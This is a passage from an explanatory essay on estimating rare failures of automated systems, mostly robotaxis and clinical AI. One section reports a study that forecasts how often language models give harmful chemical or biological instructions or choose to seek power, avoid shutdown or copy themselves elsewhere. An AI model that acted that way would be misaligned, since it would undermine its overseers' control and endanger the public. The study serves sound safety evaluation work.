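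The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. This record is weaker evidence than 7,000 independent trials would be, because the cars all depended on the same remote workers. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo employed 70 of them for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. That can work when cars need help at different times. Suppose each request takes two minutes, so 70 workers can answer 2,100 an hour. If 800 cars each send a request every 15 minutes, 3,200 arrive every hour, and the queue grows by 1,100 an hour. Testing a single car at a dark intersection would not reveal this problem, however many times the test was repeated.

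The emergency line failed at the same time. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. The blackout stopped the cars and slowed the people trying to move them, but a safety analysis might have treated these failures as independent.

A similar failure happened in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic, some on elevated roads. Police blamed a system failure and reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the company. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), a Korean news report, adds that other vehicles reportedly ran into the stopped ones and that the emergency call function failed in some cars. A crash count would include those collisions but leave out most of what went wrong.

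The delays in San Francisco don't appear in any crash count. Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes a crash if someone hits a stalled Waymo, but not if a driver swerves around the Waymo and hits something else instead. This is consistent with the human data, since police records also omit vehicles that nobody touched. But both records miss some of the harm that a badly placed car can do, and would omit a patient's death if it happened because an obstructed ambulance came late.

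Driving past a stopped school bus is another failure that comparisons of crash rates usually miss. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo linked one software fault to 12 citations for this and no collisions. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

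These incidents don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. People block ambulances and pass school buses too, and nobody has good figures for how often they do either per mile. But a low crash rate cannot rule out a fleet-wide failure during, say, an earthquake, when hundreds of stalled cars could do far more harm than they did in December.

### How a few unfamiliar miles can change the total

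The Poisson model also allows the failure rate to vary between conditions, as long as the average gives each condition the right weight. If a fleet drives a share w₁ of its miles in one condition, w₂ in another and so on, its overall rate is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates in each condition. A past record gives the average for the mix of conditions in which the fleet has driven. When the mix changes, the overall rate changes too, even if the cars drive exactly as they did before.

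Suppose that a fleet crashes at 0.1 times the human rate on familiar roads but at 10 times the human rate in some new condition. If human drivers crash equally often in both, and 5% of the fleet's miles are in the new condition, its overall rate ratio is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 0.6

At 10% it is 1.09, slightly worse than human drivers. The table's last column assumes the new condition is also twice as dangerous for humans.

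| Share of miles in the new condition | Rate ratio if humans crash equally often in both | Rate ratio if humans crash twice as often in the new condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.90 |

A fleet that is ten times as safe as humans can therefore lose its advantage after a small change in where it drives. Being ten times as dangerous as humans in some condition would be extreme, and no evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are that bad anywhere, but their driving record can't rule it out for conditions in which they have driven no miles.

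Operators can also use the formula to their advantage by avoiding conditions their cars handle badly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo slowed down but did not stop for an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded that day by restricting driving at times and places with a high risk of such floods, and later recalled 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions were sensible, because a high crash rate on flooded roads matters little if the fleet almost never drives on them. But they depend on predicting where the floods will be, and the cars' later record will contain little evidence about how they handle deep water.

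### Freeways, snow and new cities

Waymo's surface-street data offer some evidence of how well its safety record transfers between cities. The table gives injury crashes per million miles through June 2026.

| City | Human drivers | Waymo | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
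| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The rate ratio varies by a factor of 3.5 across the five cities, mostly because the human rate varies. Waymo's rates range only from 0.52 to 0.86. If Waymo's true rate were the same in all five cities, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 19% of the time. So for a sixth city like these, Waymo's rate is probably a better guide than its average reduction of 82%. The reduction would be smaller in a city with a low human crash rate.

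This is encouraging evidence that safety performance transfers between cities, although all five have mild winters and the comparison leaves out freeways. Freeways need their own baseline because humans crash less often on them. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon and colleagues found that human drivers had 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, depending on the area. Comparing a fleet's freeway driving with an average for all roads would therefore make the fleet look safer than it is. Combining both kinds of road in the fleet's own record causes a similar error. If a fleet drove as well as humans and moved 30% of its miles from surface streets to freeways with half the crash rate, its overall crash rate would fall by 15% without its driving improving.

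The freeway baseline also has to be local. Human drivers had 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta, nearly 3.5 times the rate of 0.7 in Phoenix. Some of this gap may come from differences in how police record injuries, but the rate of airbag crashes, which are easier to define, was still 2.9 times as high in Atlanta. Fatal crash rates were 14 per billion miles in Atlanta and 5 in Phoenix. A fleet with 14 fatal crashes per billion miles on Phoenix freeways would therefore match human drivers in Atlanta but have nearly three times the fatal crash rate of human drivers in Phoenix.

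Waymo's rate on surface streets is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about the same as the human rate on Phoenix freeways. If Waymo only matched that rate on those freeways, it would have no advantage over human drivers there. Freeways have no intersections, so Waymo's rate should fall there too, but intersections are where its surface-street record showed the largest improvement.

Showing an improvement takes longer on freeways because crashes are rarer there. Scanlon and colleagues calculated the miles needed for an 80% chance of a significant result on a two-sided test. The ranges cover the areas they studied.

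| True reduction on freeways | Police-reported crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21–75 million miles | 8.4–21.4 billion miles |
| 75% | 1.8–6.5 million miles | 0.7–1.9 billion miles |

By the same method, showing a 75% reduction in injury crashes would take about 4 million miles in Atlanta and 14 million in Phoenix. A fleet driving a million freeway miles a week in one of those cities could gather that evidence in a few months. For fatal crashes, it would need between 13 and 36 years.

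Waymo is still near the beginning of this process. It says its freeway mileage is limited, and it does not yet publish a freeway comparison. After the events in Phoenix in April, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures. A month later, the seven cars in the Bay Area entered construction lanes in a different way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It later recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began returning to freeways on June 25 with new software, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported on the restart in late July. Freeway miles from before May come from a system that did not reliably recognise construction zones, so they are doubtful evidence about the system that drives there now.

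There is even less evidence about snow. Waymo's comparison covers cities without appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor the human baseline includes much driving in snow. This gap is starting to matter in practice, because the company planned to expand from five American cities to more than two dozen cities by the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Suppose a fleet drove 200,000 miles a week in snow for a 15-week winter, and its cars were ten times as likely as human-driven ones to be in a fatal crash. At the national baseline of 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the fleet would still have a 60% chance of finishing the winter without a fatal crash. Less severe crashes would probably give an earlier warning, but only if they increased along with the fatal ones. If airbag crashes were also ten times as common as in Waymo's human baseline, the fleet would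 average about six in two weeks, compared with fewer than one for human drivers over the same distance.

Insurers have to set a price before a fleet has driven in a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) presents a statistical model for this, built from 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. The model combines each city's own record, which gets a weight of only 12% to 46%, with the average for all four. This gave much better predictions than treating each city separately.

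Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with similar streets, junctions and numbers of pedestrians, since downtown Phoenix may have more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs. The power analysis suggests that researchers would need data from about twelve cities to tell whether this weighting improves the predictions. Nobody can yet show statistically which existing city is the best guide to Boston or Denver.

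### What remains of the evidence after an update

The school-bus fault shows how one software release can end a safe record. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles such as buses, and this feature had caused no such trouble before the release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

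Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known event came on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. Earlier versions did not have this fault, so the tens of millions of miles they had driven could not reveal it. Combining those miles with the faulty release's miles would also have hidden the problem. If the earlier versions had driven 100 million miles and the faulty one 20 million, the combined rate of events would have been a sixth of the faulty release's true rate.

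Waymos continued to pass stopped school buses after the software fix. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports another case on March 25. The safety record therefore belongs to a system that includes the remote workers, and a change in their training or numbers can affect safety as much as new code can.

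Waymo's published comparison pools all its driverless miles, whichever software the cars were running. The pooled crash rate is the average of each version's rate, weighted by the miles that version drove. It accurately describes how the fleet's past crashes compare with those of human drivers over the same distance. It is accurate for the current version only if that version is about as safe as the average of its predecessors.

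The company defends pooling on several grounds. Its mileage has grown so quickly that recent driving makes up most of the total, and dividing the data would reduce statistical power. It adds that researchers commonly pool different versions of a safety technology, for example when they estimate the effect of automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. It also checks each new release separately before deployment, so the crash comparison is not needed for that purpose.

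The first two points are sound, and since the rate of airbag crashes has fallen over time, pooling has probably made recent versions look worse than they are. The comparison with automatic braking is less convincing. A study of several manufacturers' braking systems covers products that are mostly still on the road, so its result applies to a driver who might have any of them. Pooling several Waymo releases mostly averages software that is no longer in use. Waymo's last point is reasonable too, but it means confidence in a new release depends on the company's internal tests, which outsiders cannot check as easily as its crash record.

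How much of the old evidence should still count after an update depends on how much releases differ. Suppose 95% of releases have crash rates within a factor of 2.7 of the average. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, and Jang's model starts by assuming that the true spread is probably no larger. With an average rate ratio of 0.18 for injury crashes, a new release would probably have a ratio between 0.07 and 0.48. That release would still be much safer than human drivers, so most of this evidence still counts.

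The evidence about deaths is more fragile. With the IIHS baseline, the upper limit on Waymo's rate ratio for fatal crashes is 1.2, but it rises to about 1.7 for a new release when we allow for the same variation between releases. More driving with old software cannot remove this extra uncertainty, because it comes from changing the software.

A new release also doesn't drive for long enough for its own record to show whether it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The faulty school-bus software was in wide use for roughly nine weeks. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week covers 36 million miles in that time. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 0.6 vehicles in fatal crashes, and a release twice as deadly would have a 30% chance of being replaced before its first fatal crash. A general decline in driving quality would be much easier to spot. At its current rate, Waymo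 would have about 24 injury crashes over the same distance, and if a release doubled that number, the company should notice well before the nine weeks ended.

On average, more of the earlier evidence probably still applies after a small update than after a large one, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its worst effect. For example, a new way of predicting traffic could change how self-driving cars behave around school buses, even if the two seem unrelated. Engineers can make a better case by showing which situations a change could affect and testing those directly, although they may miss some.

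### The same software in a different hospital

The performance of clinical software can also change even if nobody updates it. A hospital may start treating different patients, record their data differently or buy a new scanner.

The best-known example is a model that the medical-records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

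Epic's documents had reported a 76% to 83% chance that the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Wong and colleagues found 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The two used different definitions of sepsis, which may explain part of the gap. Epic has since revised the model, so the study is better evidence about the risk of trusting a developer's figures at a new site than about the current product.

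A shared model can also go wrong in many hospitals at once. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, another study of the same sepsis model found that daily alerts rose by 43% across 24 American hospitals, even though they had 35% fewer patients. The model had not changed, but many patients now had a new disease with some of the same signs as sepsis. Good results from these hospitals before the pandemic would have been weaker evidence of reliability than 24 independent confirmations, because a single event could disrupt the model in all of them.

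A single hospital can check software for rare misses only slowly. At the rate in MASAI's control arm, a breast-screening centre that sees 20,000 women a year would have about 35 interval cancers among them. If new software increased that number by 50%, the centre would have about an 84% chance of finding a statistically significant rise from one year's screening, assuming it knew its usual rate exactly. If the increase were 20%, the chance would be about 31%. The centre would also have to wait another two years for the interval cancers to appear, and by then it may be using a different version of the software.

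## Extrapolating from frequent minor events to rare severe ones

When severe failures happen too rarely to test the current software, researchers can count a more frequent event, called a *surrogate*, and use it to infer how often severe failures happen. On the road, a surrogate could be a minor crash, a near miss or hard braking. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) tests hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on individual stretches of road. In cancer screening, the usual surrogate is the number of cancers found.

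The attraction is speed. With about 200 police-reported crashes for every fatal one, evidence about the first kind accumulates 200 times as fast.

### Borrowing the human ratio

To get from serious crashes to deaths, an analyst needs to know what share of serious crashes are fatal. Police records give that share for human drivers. A new system has too few crashes to give its own, so the shortcut assumes that its share is the same as the human one. Without that assumption, the calculation is

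fatal rate ratio = serious rate ratio × (system's fatal share / human fatal share)

Suppose that human drivers have 1,000 serious crashes over some distance, and 100 of them are fatal. A system with 5% of the human rate has 50 serious crashes over the same distance. If one in ten of these is fatal, as with human drivers, it has 5 fatal crashes, or 5% of the human number. But if half of them are fatal, it has 25, or 25% of the human number. That is still a big improvement, but it is five times as many fatal crashes as we would predict by assuming that the same share of serious crashes is fatal for both.

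The share of serious crashes that are fatal could rise even if the system drives well. A system that avoids most of its own mistakes will still have the crashes that other drivers cause, and those may be unusually deadly. A high fatal share would make its serious crashes a poor guide to how many deaths it will have.

The relationship between minor and severe crashes differs between human and machine drivers, although so far the difference has favoured machines. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers but 81% fewer crashes with an injury or death. People were hurt in 37% of the human crashes and at least 22% of Waymo's, partly because about half of the Waymos were empty. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's total would have underestimated the reduction in injuries.

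Even if we don't know what share of the system's surrogate crashes are fatal, their rate sets a ceiling on its rate of fatal crashes, because that share cannot exceed 100%. If one in ten serious human crashes is fatal, a system with 5% of the human rate of serious crashes can have at most 50% of the human rate of fatal ones. Waymo's rate ratio for serious crashes could be as high as 0.15, which puts its ceiling at 1.5 times the human rate of fatal crashes. For minor crashes, the ceiling is too high to be useful. With one fatal crash per 200 police-reported human crashes, a fleet with 68% fewer police-reported crashes could in principle have 64 times the human rate of fatal ones. Surrogates closer in severity to fatal crashes give a lower ceiling, but they are also rarer.

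### From near misses to contact

Near misses are more frequent still, but *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, points out that counting them does not show how likely a crash is. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists and financial analysts also use, estimates the chance of a crash from how close the near misses came. It does not need a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains.

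The analyst first chooses a measure of closeness, often *time to collision*, which is how long two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed or direction. Next comes a threshold u, such as 1 second. The analyst keeps only the events below it and records how far below it each one fell, so an event with a time to collision of 0.7 seconds gets y = 0.3. For a suitable threshold, these values approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*, in which the probability of going further than y is

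P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale parameter σ describes how spread out the values are, and the shape parameter ξ describes how quickly the extreme ones die away. Contact happens when the time to collision reaches zero, so y = u. The probability that a near miss becomes a crash is therefore

P(contact) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying this by the number of near misses in a year gives the expected number of crashes, even if the data contain none.

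The answer depends heavily on ξ. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ). When ξ is positive, extreme events are more common than that. When ξ is negative, the distribution ends at y = σ/|ξ|, and if it ends before contact, crashes are impossible under the model. The table shows the effect of ξ for 10,000 near misses, with a threshold of 1 second and σ of 0.2 seconds.

| Shape parameter ξ | Near misses under half a second | Predicted crashes |
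|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,074 | 173 |
| 0 | 821 | 67 |
| −0.1 | 563 | 10 |
| −0.15 | 436 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 313 | 0 |

Between the first and last rows, the number of close calls under half a second falls by a factor of about 3.4, while the number of predicted crashes falls from 173 to zero. Small errors in fitting the near misses produce very large errors in the predicted number of crashes.

The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of near misses beyond the threshold. If the true value is −0.1 and the analyst has 100 near misses, the 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.08, which covers most of the table. With 10,000 near misses, the interval narrows to about −0.12 to −0.08, but the predicted number of crashes would still range from 5 to 16 if σ stayed the same.

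If severe events do not follow the pattern of minor ones, a larger sample of minor events will not make the extrapolation valid. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* states that the method assumes the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. That is plausible for human drivers who tend to brake late, because they will sometimes brake too late. But a machine that fails to recognise an object may not brake at all, and this type of failure can cause a crash without any near misses beforehand.

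Suppose a fleet has 1,000 near misses, and their distribution predicts 0.1 crashes. The fleet also has a blind spot that causes an average of 0.5 crashes over the same period but no near misses. The true expected number of crashes is 0.6, six times the prediction, yet there is a 61% chance that the blind spot causes no crashes in that period.

### Checking the predictions against real crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the method at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They took near misses from traffic simulated by a model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. They simulated five separate hours at each junction, fitted the distribution to each hour and averaged the predictions. For all five junctions, the predicted number of crashes per year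 fell within the 95% interval for the real number in police records from 2021 to 2023.

The success at all five junctions is weaker evidence than it sounds. They had only 17 crashes in total over three years, so the intervals were very wide. A junction with one crash a year had an interval from 0.21 to 2.92. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals.

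The predictions were also unstable. When Liu and colleagues pooled the five hours before fitting the distribution, only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals. At one junction, the prediction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01; the actual figure was 1. At another, the estimate of ξ ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across simulated hours. Their published formula also scales the crash probability up to a year without multiplying by the number of near misses, which makes the agreement hard to interpret.

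Evidence from real driving is more encouraging. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, used near misses from a 250,000-kilometre field test and found a reasonable match with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. At the American rate, vehicles average only about half a police-reported crash over that distance, so counting crashes would have been almost uninformative. *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, a study of near misses at junctions, also found a promising relationship with historical crash counts. In a partly simulated experiment, a few weeks of observation gave confidence intervals about as narrow as those from three years of crash records. The field data, however, covered too short a period and gave very uncertain estimates.

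*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) also fitted this kind of model, using data from Waymo's sensors. It had no crashes to check against, so it tested the model on near misses left out of the fit. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. This change in the direction of the error gives reason to doubt the model's estimates for events more severe than those tested.

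How closeness is measured also matters. A car one second away from a stationary object can easily stop at 10 mph but not at 60 mph, though the time to collision is the same. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) found that changing the measure significantly changed the conclusions. Åsljung's later thesis, *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2022), reports the best results from a measure tied to the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure based on how hard a car would have to brake. It estimates the average time between failures, with confidence intervals, using field data from Volvo cars.

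Even with this method, a comparison with humans needs a representative human baseline. In *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, Morando applied the method to a system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The system came out riskier than human driving, which Morando attributes to a baseline of human drivers who may have been more cautious than ordinary drivers.

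All of these calculations estimate how often vehicles collide, and few collisions are fatal. Predicting severe crashes also requires a measure of severity, such as how much each vehicle's speed would change in the collision. Arun, Haque and colleagues (2021) combined that measure with measures of closeness at junctions in Brisbane. They found that carefully choosing compatible measures worked better than adding more of them. For driverless cars, an analyst would also have to assume that the relationship between closeness and severity is as smooth as it is for human drivers.

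### What earlier crashes revealed about Uber and Cruise

The two best-known failures of automated cars are a useful test of this kind of extrapolation, because both companies had a record of minor crashes beforehand. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the death in Tempe in March 2018 and found that Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves over the previous 18 months. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber, 25 times from behind and 8 times from the side. In two more, a passer-by vandalised a stationary car. In another, the Uber hit a bent post in a bicycle lane. In the last, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

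None of the 37 resembled the fatal crash, in which the car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The system was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

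Uber's cars had driven that 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if every trip covered the whole loop. The stretch of road where the woman died had no pedestrian injuries or deaths in its ten-year crash history. Neither that history nor Uber's earlier trips gave any warning of her death.

Near misses might have been better evidence than the 37 crashes, but only if someone had measured them independently of the system. For most of those 5.6 seconds, the system calculated that the woman was not in the car's path. If she had crossed slightly faster and escaped, its log might have shown no close call with a pedestrian. A surrogate measure that relies on a system's own perception can miss the same errors it is supposed to reveal. Video from an independent camera, or a count of how often the system lost track of people crossing the road, would have been more useful than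 those crashes.

Cruise's cars probably crashed more often than human drivers in San Francisco, which was reason enough to worry about them. But the severity of those crashes looked ordinary and gave no sign of what happened later. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 71% of Cruise's 41 reportable driverless crashes caused no injury, compared with 67% of Waymo's 64, so by that measure alone Cruise's crashes looked slightly milder.

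On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who then fell into the path of a Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two investigation reports to reconstruct what happened next. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. About a twentieth of a second later, the car started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It could have gone up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because it detected that a wheel was slipping.

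Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a minor collision, so every earlier crash after which a Cruise car moved safely out of traffic would have looked like evidence that the feature worked. Extrapolating from near misses would not have helped, because it predicts whether a car will hit someone, and the additional harm in this case came from what the car did after the impact. The consultants who investigated found no hardware or software fault, so a fault log would not have helped either. Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote worker's approval before moving again.

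These two cases are well known because they went badly, so they can't show how often minor crashes fail to predict severe ones. They do show that an earlier event is informative about a later one if the same weakness causes both. Being hit from behind 25 times has little to do with recognising a pedestrian.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem, because they may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to a public that sends billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to predict failures that a small test would miss. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested.

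Each answer is either harmful or harmless, but researchers can ask the same question many times to estimate its chance p of producing a harmful answer, which might be 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues call p the question's *elicitation probability*. Like time to collision, it measures how close a harmless result came to being harmful.

The method converts p to a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that the worst question's score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. It fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. This is like setting ξ to zero in the earlier formula instead of estimating it, which makes the forecast more stable but wrong if the assumption is wrong.

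For example, suppose the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst question in 10,000 would then have a 0.2% chance, and the worst in 100,000 a 1.7% chance.

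The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 questions designed to extract instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then checked the forecast against the actual worst case, which is harder to do with road deaths. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

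| Forecasts of the worst question | Extreme value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share that underestimated the risk | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so some of the others must have been wrong by several powers of ten. Many of those errors may not matter, because confusing a chance of one in a trillion with one in a billion has little effect on a decision. Measured as probabilities, the average errors were below 0.02. Of the forecasts that used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

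This experiment measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and looked for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any question would succeed more than half the time.

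They also tried to forecast whether models would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere. They gave each model instance different background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and had it answer multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Their average error rose to 0.14 when no bad choice had been the likelier one in the test, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model may also behave differently when it can act freely than when it picks from two options.

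Many small risks can add up even if no single question is very dangerous. If the questions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a million questions each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of this combined probability from 1,000 test questions had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20.

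All the forecasts assume that the public will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the questions differ, and people trying to misuse a model will adapt their questions to whatever works. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test. Going from 1,000 questions to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million, and no data show that it stays straight that far.

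### Cancers found and deaths prevented

In breast screening, the convenient surrogate is the number of cancers that doctors find, and AI often raises it. The hope is that finding more cancers earlier leads to fewer deaths. Roughly,

deaths prevented = extra cancers found × share that would have been fatal × share of those that earlier treatment saves

In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, or 1,400 per million. If 20% of these cancers would have been fatal and earlier treatment prevents a quarter of those deaths, finding them prevents 70 deaths per million women screened. If only 5% would have been fatal, it prevents about 18. If none would have been fatal, it prevents no deaths, and 1,400 women per million receive treatment they didn't need.

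*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, either because it grows so slowly or because the patient would die of something else first. Nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because nearly everyone who is diagnosed gets treated. Overdiagnosis can make the number of diagnoses a misleading surrogate for deaths. The clearest example is thyroid cancer in South Korea, where diagnoses rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011 as ultrasound checks became popular, but deaths from the disease hardly changed.

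Software could make this problem better or worse. If it is good at spotting small, slow-growing tumours that radiologists overlook, the extra cancers it finds will be less deadly on average than the ones radiologists find. Applying the usual death rate to them would exaggerate the benefit, much as using the human fatal share misled the analyst in the driving example.

Survival rates don't solve the problem. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer at 70 whatever her doctors do. She survives for three years after diagnosis if they find it at 67, when she has symptoms, and for seven if screening finds it at 63. Screening would raise five-year survival for women like her from 0% to 100% without any of them living longer. Overdiagnosis raises survival rates further, because it adds patients who were never going to die of the disease.

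Later screening rounds can help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. If AI finds cancers that would otherwise have surfaced a few years later, those women's later rounds should find correspondingly fewer. If the total stays higher year after year, many of the extra cancers were probably harmless. Interval cancers are a better surrogate than the number of cancers found at screening, because most of them are found through symptoms, so detecting more harmless tumours cannot lower the interval-cancer rate. But a reduction in interval cancers doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, since some of those cancers may be just as deadly when doctors find them earlier.

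A trial that counted deaths directly would have to be huge. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 women in the control group die of breast cancer over ten years, and that AI prevents a tenth of those deaths. The trial would need about 740,000 women in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the same formula as for interval cancers. It would also take at least a decade, far longer than any version of the software is likely to remain in use.

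## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulator can make drivers run red lights thousands of times a day and record how often the self-driving car crashes, without hurting anyone. But that crash rate is for a world in which people constantly run red lights, so someone has to convert it into a rate for real roads.

In *scenario-based testing*, testers run the software through short situations, or scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a child stepping into the road. If a scenario makes up a share P of the situations in real driving and the software crashes in a share f of them, the overall crash rate is again a weighted average:

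r = P₁f₁ + P₂f₂ + …

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also multiplies each term by the harm the crash would cause, to get a risk instead of a crash rate. Simulation can supply f, but P has to come from data on real roads. A developer that reports only a 99% pass rate on its scenarios therefore hasn't shown how often its vehicles will crash.

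### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous scenarios common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that a scenario has a real frequency P but the simulator draws it with frequency q. The analyst multiplies each crash in that scenario by a weight of P/q. The average weighted result is then

q₁ × (P₁/q₁) × f₁ + q₂ × (P₂/q₂) × f₂ + … = r

The q's cancel, so the estimate is right on average, as long as every scenario in which the software can crash has some chance of being drawn.

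For example, suppose that another driver runs a red light in one of every 100,000 junction crossings, and that the software crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash in 5 million crossings. A simulation of 10,000 ordinary crossings would almost certainly show no crash. If the simulator puts a red-light runner in half of them, the software will have about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is

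100 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = 2 in 10 million

which is correct, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.4. Ordinary simulation would need 500 million crossings for the same precision.

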